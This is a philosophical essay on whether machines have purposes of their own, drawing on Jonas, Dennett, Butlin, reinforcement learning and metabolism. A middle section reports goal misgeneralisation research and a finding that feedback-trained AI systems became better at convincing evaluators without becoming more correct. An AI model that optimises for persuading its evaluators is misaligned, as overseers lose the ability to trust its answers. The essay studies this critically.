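One possible reply to Jonas is to deny that human beings have purposes in any better sense than machines do. Dennett (1988) defends a view of this kind in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, though he was arguing with Jerry Fodor, John Searle, Fred Dretske and others, not with Jonas. His subject was intentionality, the way that thoughts and sentences are about things. An encyclopedia is about things only because people write and read it, so its intentionality is derived. Dennett's opponents held that human minds have original intentionality, which they do not borrow from anyone. Nahas (2025) notes in *Organisms as Agents* that philosophers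 have long framed the debate about purpose in living things in the same way, with artefacts taking their purposes from outside and organisms appearing to have their own.

Dennett's first machine is the two-bitser, his name for the device that recognises quarters in an American soft-drink machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a certain state and accepts the coin. It also makes mistakes, such as accepting a worthless metal disc. This is a mistake only because the makers and owners wanted the device to detect quarters. Physically, nothing has gone wrong, because the disc has the weight, size and material that the device responds to.

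Suppose somebody ships the device to Panama. The quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 were struck on American quarter stock, and vending machines cannot distinguish them from quarters. In Panama, accepting one is correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, although nothing inside the device has changed. Dennett imagines a counter on the device that stands at 1,435,792 after ten years' service and keeps counting in Panama. He does not think this history settles whether accepting the first quarter-balboa is correct. That depends on whether someone, such as the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder, chose the device because it could detect quarter-balboas; if it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing.

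Jonas could agree with all of this. The device serves whoever installs it, and its purpose can change so easily because that purpose never belonged to the device.

The second machine is a harder case for Jonas. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie in a hibernation capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for over 400 years, and you cannot rely on your descendants to look after it. You could fix it in one well-supplied place, like a plant, or put it inside a giant robot that moves about like an animal, finding energy and avoiding danger. Other sleepers may have robots too, so yours will have to compete with them and sometimes form alliances. Because you will be unconscious, the robot must make its own plans. It will arrive at goals you never thought of, some of which may take a century, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon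 you.

Dennett's opponents have to say that the robot has no purposes of its own, since you built it to keep you alive and everything it does comes from that. (Dretske thought that it could not have original intentionality when first made, but might acquire it through learning.) Dennett applies the same reasoning to us. According to the biologist Richard Dawkins, natural selection shaped our bodies as survival machines for our genes. If the robot's purposes are borrowed because it exists to preserve you, then ours are borrowed too, because we exist to preserve our genes, and we have no special kind of purpose that the robot lacks.

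### Whether natural selection has purposes to lend

Jonas could answer that a thing can only be given a purpose by someone who has one. The torpedo's purpose comes from a commander who wants a ship sunk, and the robot's comes from a sleeper who wants to wake up, but nobody wanted our genes preserved. In the chapter on Darwinism in *The Phenomenon of Life*, Jonas calls natural selection "a negative substitute for teleology", meaning that it explains why some forms of life disappear but not how any of them arise. A process that only removes things has no aims to pass on to the surviving organisms, so their purposes must be their own.

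Dennett grants that genes cannot think and that we speak of their interests only as if they had any, and he asks how our literal purposes could depend on metaphorical ones. He answers that natural selection responds to reasons without representing them. Hearts spread because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make, and this was true before anyone knew it. He concludes that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does. This is a good defence of saying that hearts are for pumping blood, but a much weaker defence of the claim that selection has a purpose it could pass on to us, since hearts spread without anyone trying to get blood pumped.

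A more technical version of Jonas's point comes from the philosophy of biology. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, draws on an argument by Elliott Sober. A mother has two offspring, one with a useful new trait and one without. The one without it dies, and the other has a child that inherits the trait. Sober holds that mutation and inheritance explain why the child has the trait, and that its uncle's death does not. If so, selection cannot explain why we have the minds we have, and our purposes cannot derive from it. The argument is controversial, and Nanay himself had argued that selection can help explain traits when changes build up over generations and resources are limited. He therefore claims only that Dennett's position depends on a disputed view.

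Nanay has a second objection, which would hold even if Sober were wrong. That someone designed a corkscrew to open bottles is enough to explain why opening bottles is its function. Selection did not act on my heart in this way, because it acted on my ancestors' hearts. To conclude that my heart has the function of pumping blood, we must first count it as the same type of thing as theirs. Nanay considers three ways to do this:

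- By function. This is circular, since the function is what we are trying to explain.
- By shape and structure. Hearts differ too much for this, since a fish has a single pump with one auricle, and a badly malformed heart is still a heart.
- By common descent, so that two organs are of the same type if copies of the same genes produce them. But an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian would then be of the same type. Counting only recent copies does not help, because the only way to decide what is recent enough is to ask when the function changed.

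He concludes that selection does not determine what our minds are for in the way a programmer determines what a computer is for, and that a computer's intentionality is derived in a way ours is not. He adds that this does not show computers cannot think.

I doubt this would persuade Dennett, who does not accept that a designer's intention settles what an artefact is for. In the same chapter he imagines someone who sets out to make a pocket watch and produces a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. He thinks what a thing does well is a better guide to its function than what its maker had in mind. The objection works better as a defence of Jonas, who does think a machine's purpose comes from the people who make and use it. He can hold that view without having to say the same about organisms and natural selection.

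But relying on the absence of a lender is a problem, because some animals have one. In a 2025 dialogue on Jonas and Darwin, the biologist Timothy Jackson objects that Jonas took his picture of selection from later neo-Darwinism, whereas for Darwin the environment consists mostly of other organisms with desires and preferences of their own. For generations, farmers have deliberately bred hens to lay more eggs. If an animal's purposes were its own only when no one with a purpose had shaped it, a laying hen's hunger would be borrowed, while a wild jungle fowl's would be its own. But both birds scratch for grain because they need to eat, so the hen's hunger is its own too.

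Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that the best model of a cat is another cat, whether born of a cat or synthesised in a laboratory. The synthetic cat would have a maker with definite intentions, but if it lived as other cats do, Jonas would have to allow that it chases mice for itself. So a thing's history, including who made it and why, does not settle whether it has purposes of its own.

This weakens both sides. Jonas cannot conclude that a torpedo lacks purposes from the fact that engineers built it. Dennett has shown that our purposes are derived, in the sense that they have an outside origin, but not that they belong to anyone else. Jonas was asking whose they are now. Dennett himself says that our interests may diverge from those of our genes, and that we can ignore the goal of preserving our genes and decide for ourselves what to live for. When a couple choose not to have children,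 the choice is theirs even though natural selection shaped the brains that made it.

Suppose the capsule fails in 2300 and the sleeper dies, but the robot goes on looking for energy and avoiding danger. Jonas could call it a leftover instrument, like a tool whose owner has died. That is easy to accept for a torpedo that runs for a few minutes after its crew has drowned, but harder for a robot that makes plans and alliances for another century with nobody left to serve. Still, Dennett's argument does not show that the robot has purposes of its own, because it only puts the robot's purposes and ours on the same footing.

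The dispute depends on Jonas's last premise, that a torpedo with a purposeless device in the pilot's place must itself be without a purpose. His opponents can accept his other premises, that no part of the torpedo has the purpose, that the pilot's purpose was his own, and that feedback alone creates no new owner, and still hold that some more complex arrangement of purposeless parts would have a purpose. Jonas cannot rule this out in general, because on his own view a cat is such an arrangement. He has to show that cats have something that both torpedoes and Dennett's robot lack.

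## Goals that no designer chose

Jonas wrote that when a machine misses the goal, it is "missing our goal". This is easy to accept for a torpedo, because engineers decided that it should home on ships and built its steering gear to do so. People who train a controller decide less. They choose what to reward and what situations the program encounters in training, and the program may end up steering toward something none of them intended. It has then missed our goal, as Jonas said, but his sentence leaves open whose goal it reaches instead.

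### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning program acts in steps. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and its policy picks an action. The action brings a reward and helps determine the next state. The policy is now usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights so that the program collects more reward over a whole run, even if it collects less at the next step.

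The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, the method behind most image classifiers. When a classifier mislabels a photograph of a panda, it is given the right label at once, and its answer doesn't affect which photograph comes next. A reinforcement learner is given only a score, never the right action, and its action changes what it faces next. The training method therefore has to work out which earlier actions contributed to a late reward.

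One common method is Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action it calculates the error in that estimate:

R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here R is the reward the program has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program then corrects part of the error.

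Suppose a reward of 10 is two steps away, γ is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and the program corrects half of each error. On the first run, the first step brings no reward and leads to a state with an estimate of 0, so its own estimate stays at 0. The second step brings the reward of 10, and its estimate rises to 5. On the second run, the first step has an error of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. After many runs, the estimates settle near 9 for the first step and 10 for the second, and the program reliably takes the first step although that step never brings a reward itself. The correction is again negative feedback, applied to the program's own estimates.

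A network that plays a video game from the picture on the screen does not receive the reward it was trained with as an input. The training procedure uses the reward to adjust the weights, and once training stops, the owners could delete the reward without changing a single move. Still, researchers often speak of reward and goal as if they were the same thing. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the "reward hypothesis" as one of the field's dogmas. This hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising a reward signal. Even if designers can express any goal as a reward, it does not follow that the trained program pursues what earned the reward.

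### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past enemies and other obstacles. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, describes the goal as collecting the single coin at the end of the level.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels of this game for 200 million steps. Collecting the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level. The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random reachable spot. The agent handled the obstacles as well as before, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers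 call this failure goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the goal of collecting coins did not.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

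Researchers reduced the failure by changing the training levels while keeping the reward the same. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better if 2 percent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the failure, then trained an agent on levels with the coin anywhere in the last fifth. That agent collected coins wherever they lay. The original levels could not reliably produce this result, because an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads right always earn the same 10 points there. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour whichever of two such goals is easier to learn.

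The agent might have learned to look for the wall at the end of the level rather than to head right. To test this, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. They also looked at the critic, a part of the system whose estimates of future reward guide changes to the policy during training. Its estimate was highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Although the researchers had rewarded the agent for reaching coins, the critic valued the wall most and the policy moved right.

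In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. They rewarded it for opening chests, each of which used up a key. When they put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of a run trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

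In the other experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Langosco and colleagues count this as a failure only by assuming that someone wanted lines and not gems. The training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, and if the designers had not decided either, the agent's choice did not go against any goal of theirs.

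### Preferences nobody trained

Later work suggests that such leanings can be systematic. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes. Some learned to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and others learned to reach one kind and then another. The researchers then had every agent choose between the two objects in each of 276 pairs, some of which included a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training.

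The researchers tested whether each agent's choices were consistent. If an agent picks crosses over rings and rings over diamonds, it should pick crosses over diamonds by a wider margin. For each agent, they gave every object a score, using the gap between two scores to predict how often the agent would choose one object over the other. With a gap of 1, the agent should choose the higher-scoring object about 73 percent of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88 percent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, although nothing in training had rewarded this kind of consistency.

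Earlier training also affected the agents' later preferences. After learning to reach a second object, agents still favoured features of the first, even when the second object did not share them. If the two objects had a feature in common, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences significantly. The agents are small networks in toy mazes. Brown and Young present them as a controlled setting for a problem that also arises with large models, which developers train in several stages, some of them intended to shape the model's values. They cite work from 2025 and 2026 in which large models behaved in unexpected and often worrying ways, particularly after further training on a new objective. In their view, this work shows what can go wrong but gives no way to predict it.

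The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which the problem was what people had rewarded. Their feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. This is weaker evidence of a goal than the CoinRun result, because the systems may be seeking the evaluators' approval or may simply have picked up a persuasive style. Nobody can tell which without a test like the CoinRun wall that lets the agent through.

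### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener anticipated this kind of trouble in a 1960 paper. He wrote that if we use machines that act too fast for us to interfere once we have started them, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) quotes the paper as an early statement of the problem of aligning machines with human values.

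The evaluators' case fits this warning well, since they wanted correct answers and rewarded convincing ones. The coin case is different, because the researchers rewarded exactly the goal they had named and the agent learned something else. Wiener assumed that a machine's purpose is one that somebody gave it, though perhaps carelessly. In CoinRun, people provided a reward and a set of levels, and these were compatible with more than one purpose.

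His wording also partly fits each side of the dispute with Jonas. He writes of using a machine "to achieve our purposes", which Jonas could have written himself. But in the same passage he describes the human and the machine as two agencies that attempt to achieve a common purpose. Jonas could not accept the second description, because two parties can share a purpose only if each of them has it.

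### Nobody's goal, or the agent's

Jonas would answer that the agent missed the designers' goal and that there is no other goal to ask about. He is right about the coin, though it was the designers' goal only in a limited sense. Langosco and colleagues designed their experiments to demonstrate failures of this kind, so when the agent ran past the coin, it did what they hoped to see. Reaching the coin was the goal of the game, which they adopted for the test.

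This answer leaves out what the agent did well. A torpedo with a jammed rudder misses the ship and accomplishes nothing else, but the CoinRun agent got past the obstacles and reached the right-hand end in level after level. Since nobody else had the goal of getting there, it may seem to have been the agent's own.

The inference fails even for a thermostat. Suppose somebody brushes against the dial and moves it from 20 degrees to 25 without noticing. The thermostat will now hold the house at 25 as reliably as it held it at 20, though nobody chose the new temperature. Hardly anyone would say that the thermostat has acquired a goal of its own. The new setting is nobody's goal, and the same may be true of running to the right.

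"It heads right" describes a real pattern in the agent's behaviour. It correctly predicted what the agent would do at a wall unlike any it had met, where "it heads for the wall" predicted something else. As with the measures of goal-directedness discussed earlier, a good prediction does not show that the goal belongs to the agent. "Heading right" may be only a pattern that observers describe as a goal. The agent that chased keys in the corner of the screen gives this view some support, because it is hard to say what goal that behaviour served. Langosco and colleagues write only that an agent like theirs *appears* to optimise a different reward, and they accept that other objectives might explain the same behaviour. For the goal to be the agent's own, something has to be added to the pattern, and for Butlin that is a history of learning.

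### Butlin's minimal agents

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues, as he did in a 2022 paper, that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. He adds that those which use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

Butlin's argument starts from the idea that an agent's activity can go well or badly by some standard that is not arbitrary. A glacier changes its surroundings, but there is nothing it is supposed to do. Natural selection can supply such a standard, as it does for hearts, and so can learning from feedback, which keeps the weights that have the right effects and alters the others. A trained system can therefore have functions, but having a function is not enough for having a goal, since a heart has a function and is not an agent.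 Butlin holds that a system has a goal only if the whole system has learned to produce outputs because of what they make possible later in the same interaction. A program that has learned to take a first step that earns nothing, because it leads to a reward, meets this condition. An image classifier does not, because its answers never affect which picture it sees next.

On this view a policy still counts as an agent after its owners have frozen it, because its outputs still result from that history. Kenton and colleagues generally denied this, because a frozen policy does not adapt when its actions have new effects. Butlin also holds that if engineers trained a second network by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's every move, only the original would be an agent. So he agrees with Jonas, against the 1943 paper, that two things can behave alike even if only one of them has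 a goal. But he thinks the difference depends on how the behaviour came about, whereas Jonas thought it depended on whether the thing was alive.

Several objections apply:

- Dennett asked in 1991 why the history has to be one of learning, when evolution or a designer could have set up the same connections. Butlin mentions the reply that thermostats would then be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He calls this reply unsatisfying, and for the purposes of his paper he takes the learning requirement as given.
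- *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the field's habit of calling trained networks "agents" assumes the conclusion, and recommends the neutral word "policy". Butlin set out to vindicate the habit, and part of his case against the image classifier is that nobody would naturally call it an agent.
- Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked unity of purpose, which systems need mechanisms to achieve. The CoinRun system had little of it, with a critic that favoured the wall and a policy that went straight through.
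- An adult human being who came into existence by chance, as an exact copy of someone alive, would have no history of learning. Butlin accepts that this person would not be an agent at first. The same should then hold for the synthetic cat of the 1943 paper if it left the laboratory fully grown, although it would be hungry straight away.

The coin also makes it unclear which goal the agent's history of reward supplies. On Butlin's account, a learned action succeeds when it contributes to greater reward. The CoinRun agent learned to run right because doing so led to the coin, so it fails by the standard of its own history when it runs past the coin. But people chose that standard when they attached 10 points to the coin. If the agent's goal is to get the coin, then missing it is also missing our goal, as Jonas said. If its goal is to reach the right-hand end, then nobody chose the goal, but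 the history of reward no longer explains why reaching that end counts as success.

Butlin could reply that an outside origin does not make a goal someone else's, just as breeding a hen does not make its hunger the farmer's. That is fair, but it only answers an objection to calling the goal the agent's own, without giving a reason to call it that. Langosco and colleagues also draw a comparison with evolution. Human beings care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible, although evolution favoured those desires because they led to descendants. We can tell that a good dinner is a person's own goal because we know that the person gets hungry. Butlin says that his account does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. It sets a lower threshold, which reinforcement learners may well pass without having purposes in Jonas's sense.

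### Goals from a prompt

A language-model agent usually receives its goal as written text. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of university slides on Butlin and his opponents, describes a simulated town of 25 characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023. At every time step, software puts a character's biography, goals, observations and relevant memories into a prompt, asks a language model what the character should do next, and carries out the answer. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others, collected suggestions and coordinated the event.

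In 2022 Butlin denied that a language model trained only to predict the next word is an agent, because its outputs do not affect its inputs during training. According to the slides, he later accepted that Park's characters are agents, since their memories and explicit goals let them learn which actions serve those goals. But he doubts that they have desires, because the designers fix their goals and the characters do not revise them, although they do reflect on their memories. He compares them to the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across but sees no value in doing so. If the characters have no desires, Taylor, who held that purposeful behaviour requires a desire, would have had to conclude that the party was not the character's purpose.

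The closest human parallel to a prompted model is the pilot under orders, whose commander's instruction worked only because it appealed to something he already wanted. A prompt works because training has made the model likely to follow instructions. That likelihood can be described as the model's version of wanting to obey, or as the equivalent of the wiring that makes a torpedo turn towards ships rather than away from them, and both descriptions fit the behaviour.

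Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini, Butlin's opponents in the slides, propose that a thing has mental states only if nobody else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. A marionette fails this test because the puppeteer decides each movement, while a language agent passes because no designer decides its individual outputs. But a homing torpedo seems to pass too, since nobody on board the submarine decides its individual turns.

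In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) sorts agents by whether somebody holds a mandate over them, meaning a revocable authorisation to act on that person's behalf, regardless of where their goals came from. A coding agent working for a developer is delegated, while a program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous. This is a sensible way to decide who is responsible for what a machine does, but it cannot tell us whether the machine has purposes of its own, because a pilot under orders counts as delegated and plainly has purposes of their own.

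A pilot whose mission is cancelled still wants to get home. Similarly, a language-model agent whose owner deletes the goal from its prompt keeps the tendencies that its training produced. If feedback has made it good at winning over evaluators, it will remain so, although nobody instructed it to do this and the people who gave the feedback did not intend it. Jonas's claim that machines have only derived purposes is therefore false if it means that some person chose whatever a machine steers towards. That was reasonable to believe about the servo-mechanisms of 1953, but learned controllers are a counterexample.

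The claim can also mean that a machine's failures matter only to people, and learned goals do not change this. When the CoinRun agent ran past the coin in a test level, it missed out on 10 points. The network does not receive its score, and because training was over, the score could no longer change it. During training, a low score did change the network's policy, but it took away nothing the program needed to run. In the test, the agent would have been no better or worse off if it had gone for the coin, stopped at the wall or stood still at the start.

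## Need and concern as the source of purpose

In the last part of the 1953 essay, Jonas argued that animals have purposes and machines do not because living things are "creatures of need". In his view, they act because they lack something, ultimately what they need to stay alive. A fox that keeps missing hares goes hungry and eventually dies, but the CoinRun agent lost nothing when it ran past the coin.

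### Running and resting

Jonas argues that a feedback machine exists whether it is running or at rest, while an organism has to keep going because its existence consists in keeping going. A torpedo lying in its rack is as much a torpedo as one chasing a ship. But when a fox's breathing, circulation and chemistry stop for good, the fox no longer exists, even though its body remains.

The activity that has to continue is metabolism. In *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade*, the Portuguese translation of a lecture he gave in Amsterdam in 1991, Jonas (2009) compares how things stay in existence. A proton, a stone or a planet persists without doing anything to keep itself in existence. An organism lasts only by taking in matter, using it for a while and giving it off again. If a biologist found exactly the same particles in an animal on two visits far enough apart, she would conclude that it had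 died soon after the first.

In *The Phenomenon of Life*, Jonas argues that fuel only passes through an engine. It does not become part of the cylinders or pistons, and the engine remains the same engine when the tank is empty. A fox, by contrast, builds its body from the hares it eats. Petrol is therefore an operating requirement, a condition for the car to do what somebody wants it to do, whereas the fox needs food to exist at all.

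In Jonas's sense, a thing has a need when it would cease to exist without a certain supply and its own activity uses that supply to keep it in existence. A snowman depends on cold weather, and a car will eventually rust away unless someone keeps it dry, but neither has needs of its own. Jonas deals with such cases in the lecture by separating mortality from mere destructibility. Enough force will shatter a diamond, but a diamond does nothing to stay whole. Organisms are things "whose being is their own doing", a phrase from his essay on biological individuality that Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux (2020) quote in full in *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life’s Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas’ Philosophical Biology*.

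### Needful freedom

In *The Phenomenon of Life*, Jonas calls this condition "needful freedom". An organism is free from any particular matter. Some of the carbon in a loaf of bread becomes part of a woman's body and later leaves as breath, and she is the same woman throughout. But she needs to keep replacing what she loses. In a wartime letter to his wife, Jonas (1944, *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*) says that a living form stays itself only by changing its matter, and that it would cease to be if it ever became something that merely continues.

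When Jonas called a bacterium free, he meant that it can outlast its own material, which a stone cannot do. He insisted that this freedom is also a constraint, because the organism has no choice but to keep exercising it. In the 1991 lecture he contrasted an organism, which can use the world but dies if it doesn't, with an atom, which would go on existing if everything around it were destroyed.

Jonas thought that DNA and nerve cells did not take part in the exchange of matter. Dheur and Saupe (2018), in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas*, discuss whether he was right. Either way, the exception does little harm to his argument about purpose. He has to defend the body's dependence on a constant supply of matter, and a body can depend on that supply completely while keeping some of its atoms for eighty years. Most nerve cells in the human cortex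 last a lifetime, but they die within minutes without oxygen from the blood.

### Hunger makes the goal

Jonas objected that cybernetics describes an animal in terms of perception and motility, the capacity to move itself, but omits emotion, which connects them. A hungry lion and a lion that has just eaten can both see a zebra and run to it, but only the hungry one treats it as prey. Jonas concluded that appetite, fear and the other emotions, not sense data, make an object a goal to reach or avoid. He regarded emotion as the animal form of a more basic drive, which in the simplest organisms is only the constant effort of metabolism.

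Another essay in the 1966 book, "To Move and to Feel", explains why animals have emotions and plants apparently do not. A plant's roots already touch the water they absorb. An animal's food is somewhere else, so the animal must cross a gap between needing it and getting it. A fox that perceives a hare across a field has to run to reach it, and the fox's appetite has to last through the chase, or the fox would give up as soon as running became tiring.

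An engineer might object that this only adds a third component to the design. When a robot vacuum cleaner's battery runs low, it stops cleaning and looks for its charging dock. The battery reading changes the robot's target, just as hunger changes the lion's. If emotion mattered only because it switches an animal between goals, the vacuum cleaner would have something equivalent.

Jonas therefore has to rely on what the signal indicates. A robot cleaner that never finds its dock stops undamaged and works again when somebody carries it back, whereas a low reading in the lion is a sign that it has begun to consume its own body. So the point about emotion is not an independent argument against the machine, because its strength depends on the contrast between running and resting.

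### Asking the pilot why

Jonas also arrives at concern by asking the torpedo's pilot a series of "why" questions. The pilot might answer that he moves the rudder to get back on course, and that he wants to be on course to hit the ship. Hitting it may help end the war, which would let him go home to his family. An account of the feedback loop covers only the rudder and the course. For Jonas, the questions end only at what Sachs calls the pilot's ultimate concern, his idea of what is worthwhile in a human life.

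The same questions about a self-steering torpedo soon stop being about the torpedo. It turns its rudder to stay on course, and it stays on course to hit the ship, but the next answer is that the crew wants the ship sunk. With a fox the answers stay with the fox. It crouches to catch the hare, it catches the hare to eat, and it eats to stay alive. (Someone who agrees with Dawkins would continue with the fox's genes, but natural selection does not want anything in the way a crew does.)

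The questions about the fox end at its survival, while those about the pilot end at something he cares about, which may not be his survival.

### From need to concern

Laid out in steps, Jonas's argument is roughly this:

1. An organism exists only as long as it keeps up its metabolism.
2. To keep it up, the organism has to obtain matter and energy from surroundings that may fail to provide them.
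3. So an organism would cease to exist if its own activity stopped obtaining certain things.
4. So an organism is concerned about its continued existence.
5. This concern turns some things into goals, such as food to find or a predator to escape.
6. So an organism has purposes of its own.
7. A machine exists whether it runs or rests, so it has no such need and no such concern.
8. Nothing has purposes of its own unless it has a concern that comes from need.
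9. So a machine has no purposes of its own.

Steps 1 to 3 are biological claims that a scientist could check from outside. Step 4 is a different kind of claim, because it moves from what would happen to the organism to what matters to it. Even a human being can need something to survive and feel no concern about it. The urge to breathe comes mostly from a build-up of carbon dioxide in the blood, so a worker who walks into a tank full of nitrogen feels no distress at the lack of oxygen and passes out within a minute or so.

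Jonas can reply that the worker is concerned about staying alive, and that he would care about the oxygen if he knew. That seems right, but then the concern has to be for the organism's existence as a whole, and nobody can establish it by listing the organism's requirements one at a time.

In the 1953 essay, Jonas partly hides the step by tracing need to both the necessity of self-renewal and the organism's basic urge to continue. If "need" already includes the urge, step 4 follows immediately, but the difficulty shifts to the earlier claim that a bacterium has needs in this full sense, and not merely requirements.

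Hverven and Netland (2021) separate two claims about organisms in *Projection or encounter?*, a paper on enactivism, a school of cognitive science that looks for the origins of mind in how living things maintain themselves. The first claim, which goes back to Kant, is that an organism's parts produce each other and the whole, so the end of the organism's activity is to produce itself. The second is that this end is in some sense present to the organism, so that it has a concerned point of view. Ezequiel Di Paolo, an enactivist, argued in 2005 that self-production alone does not give an organism a point of view. The organism must also be adaptive, meaning that it can register when its state is moving towards the limit of what it can survive, and can act to turn back.

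The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* searches for sugar in a way that looks something like concern for its own needs. It swims in straight runs and occasionally tumbles into a random new direction. It compares the current sugar concentration with the concentration a few seconds earlier and tumbles less often if the sugar is increasing, so over many runs it drifts towards higher concentrations. A cell that just metabolised the sugar around it until none was left would have the same need, but its behaviour would not look like concern.

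Di Paolo's condition improves Jonas's argument but makes it depend on feedback. A system that compares its state with a limit and acts on the difference is using feedback, much as Rosenblueth and colleagues described it. On Sachs's reading, Jonas thought feedback was at best necessary for purpose, not sufficient. If Di Paolo is right, need is not sufficient either, and a system has a purpose of its own only if it has feedback that controls whether it goes on existing.

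Even this may not be enough for Jonas, depending on what he means by concern. In the 1991 lecture he said that nothing can be worthwhile unless something feels it. He suspected that feeling began very faintly in the first cells that maintained and multiplied themselves, but admitted that we cannot know where it began. If concern includes feeling, the example of the swimming bacterium doesn't establish step 4, and Jonas faces the charge that he projects human inwardness onto metabolism, which *Encounter and Otherness* examines. There is also the problem of whether we could know that a bacterium is concerned. If concern does not include feeling, it means regulating one's own survival. Biologists can study that, but nothing in the definition limits it to living things.

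### A candle flame

A candle flame melts the wax beneath it. The liquid wax climbs the wick and turns to vapour, which burns and gives off more heat, while the hot gas rises and draws in fresh air from below. The flame's matter changes completely from one second to the next, but the flame keeps its shape. It can also light another candle. It exists only as long as it keeps burning. It therefore seems to satisfy steps 1 to 3, although nobody thinks it is concerned about getting more wax.

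In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener wrote that the body's individuality is like a flame's, not a stone's, because a body and a flame are both patterns that last while their material passes through. Jonas agrees that the body is such a pattern. Ludwig von Bertalanffy, a biologist who became Jonas's friend in Canada, classed organisms as open systems, which exchange materials with their surroundings. *The meaning of life* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) explains that Bertalanffy thought such a system gains some independence by keeping the flow in balance. A candle flame is also an open system, and it keeps its flow in balance as long as the wax lasts.

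Jonas could say that the flame has no inwardness. This is probably true, but he cannot assume it here, because need was supposed to be the test of which things have inwardness.

Sachs gets a better answer from the theory of biological organisation he defends. A flame does not make the wick or the wax that hold it in place, and it uses up both. In a cell, enzymes build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart. The structures that direct the cell's chemistry are products of that chemistry, and they depend on each other. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who helped develop the theory, call this closure. Sachs thinks closure, together with a constant flow of energy and matter from outside, explains needful freedom in scientific terms, which Jonas thought was impossible.

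Closure shows that cells and flames maintain themselves in different ways, but it is less clear why closure should make the cell concerned. Di Paolo's condition addresses this more directly. When the wax is nearly gone, a flame burns just as it did before, and then it goes out. A bacterium can change what it does in time to find another source of food. When *E. coli* has used up the glucose in a broth that also contains lactose, it stops growing for a while, makes the enzymes that digest lactose, and then starts growing again.

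The best reply to the flame counterexample is that a flame depends on fuel but does nothing to get it. Jonas would then have to give up the idea that existing only by one's own activity is enough for having purposes.

### Spores and dried tardigrades

The flame cannot rest and has no purposes. Some animals pose the opposite problem because they can rest almost completely. Tardigrades, for example, are less than a millimetre long and live in moss and other damp places. When the moss dries out, many species pull in their legs, lose nearly all their water and shrivel into a barrel shape. Their metabolism falls to about a ten-thousandth of its normal rate or less, and biologists disagree about whether it stops altogether. In 2014 Japanese researchers thawed moss collected in Antarctica in 1983 and revived tardigrades from it, one of which later laid eggs.

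Bacterial spores can stay dormant even longer than dried tardigrades, and a human embryo in liquid nitrogen has almost no metabolism. By Jonas's contrast between organisms and machines, all three should be dead. He had written to his wife, Lore, that a living being falls back into the indifference of mere matter when its self-production ceases. Yet a dried tardigrade revives in water, much as a machine starts when it is switched on.

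Jonas might say that a little metabolism always continues. His philosophy would then depend on a claim that measurements could disprove, and that claim is almost certainly false for the embryo.

Jonas might also accept that the dried tardigrade is not alive, and say that it comes back to life. But he explains an organism's identity over time as a continuous performance. If the performance stops for thirty years, only a structure that stayed in place connects the animal that dried out with the one that laid eggs, so during those years the tardigrade had the same kind of identity as a stone.

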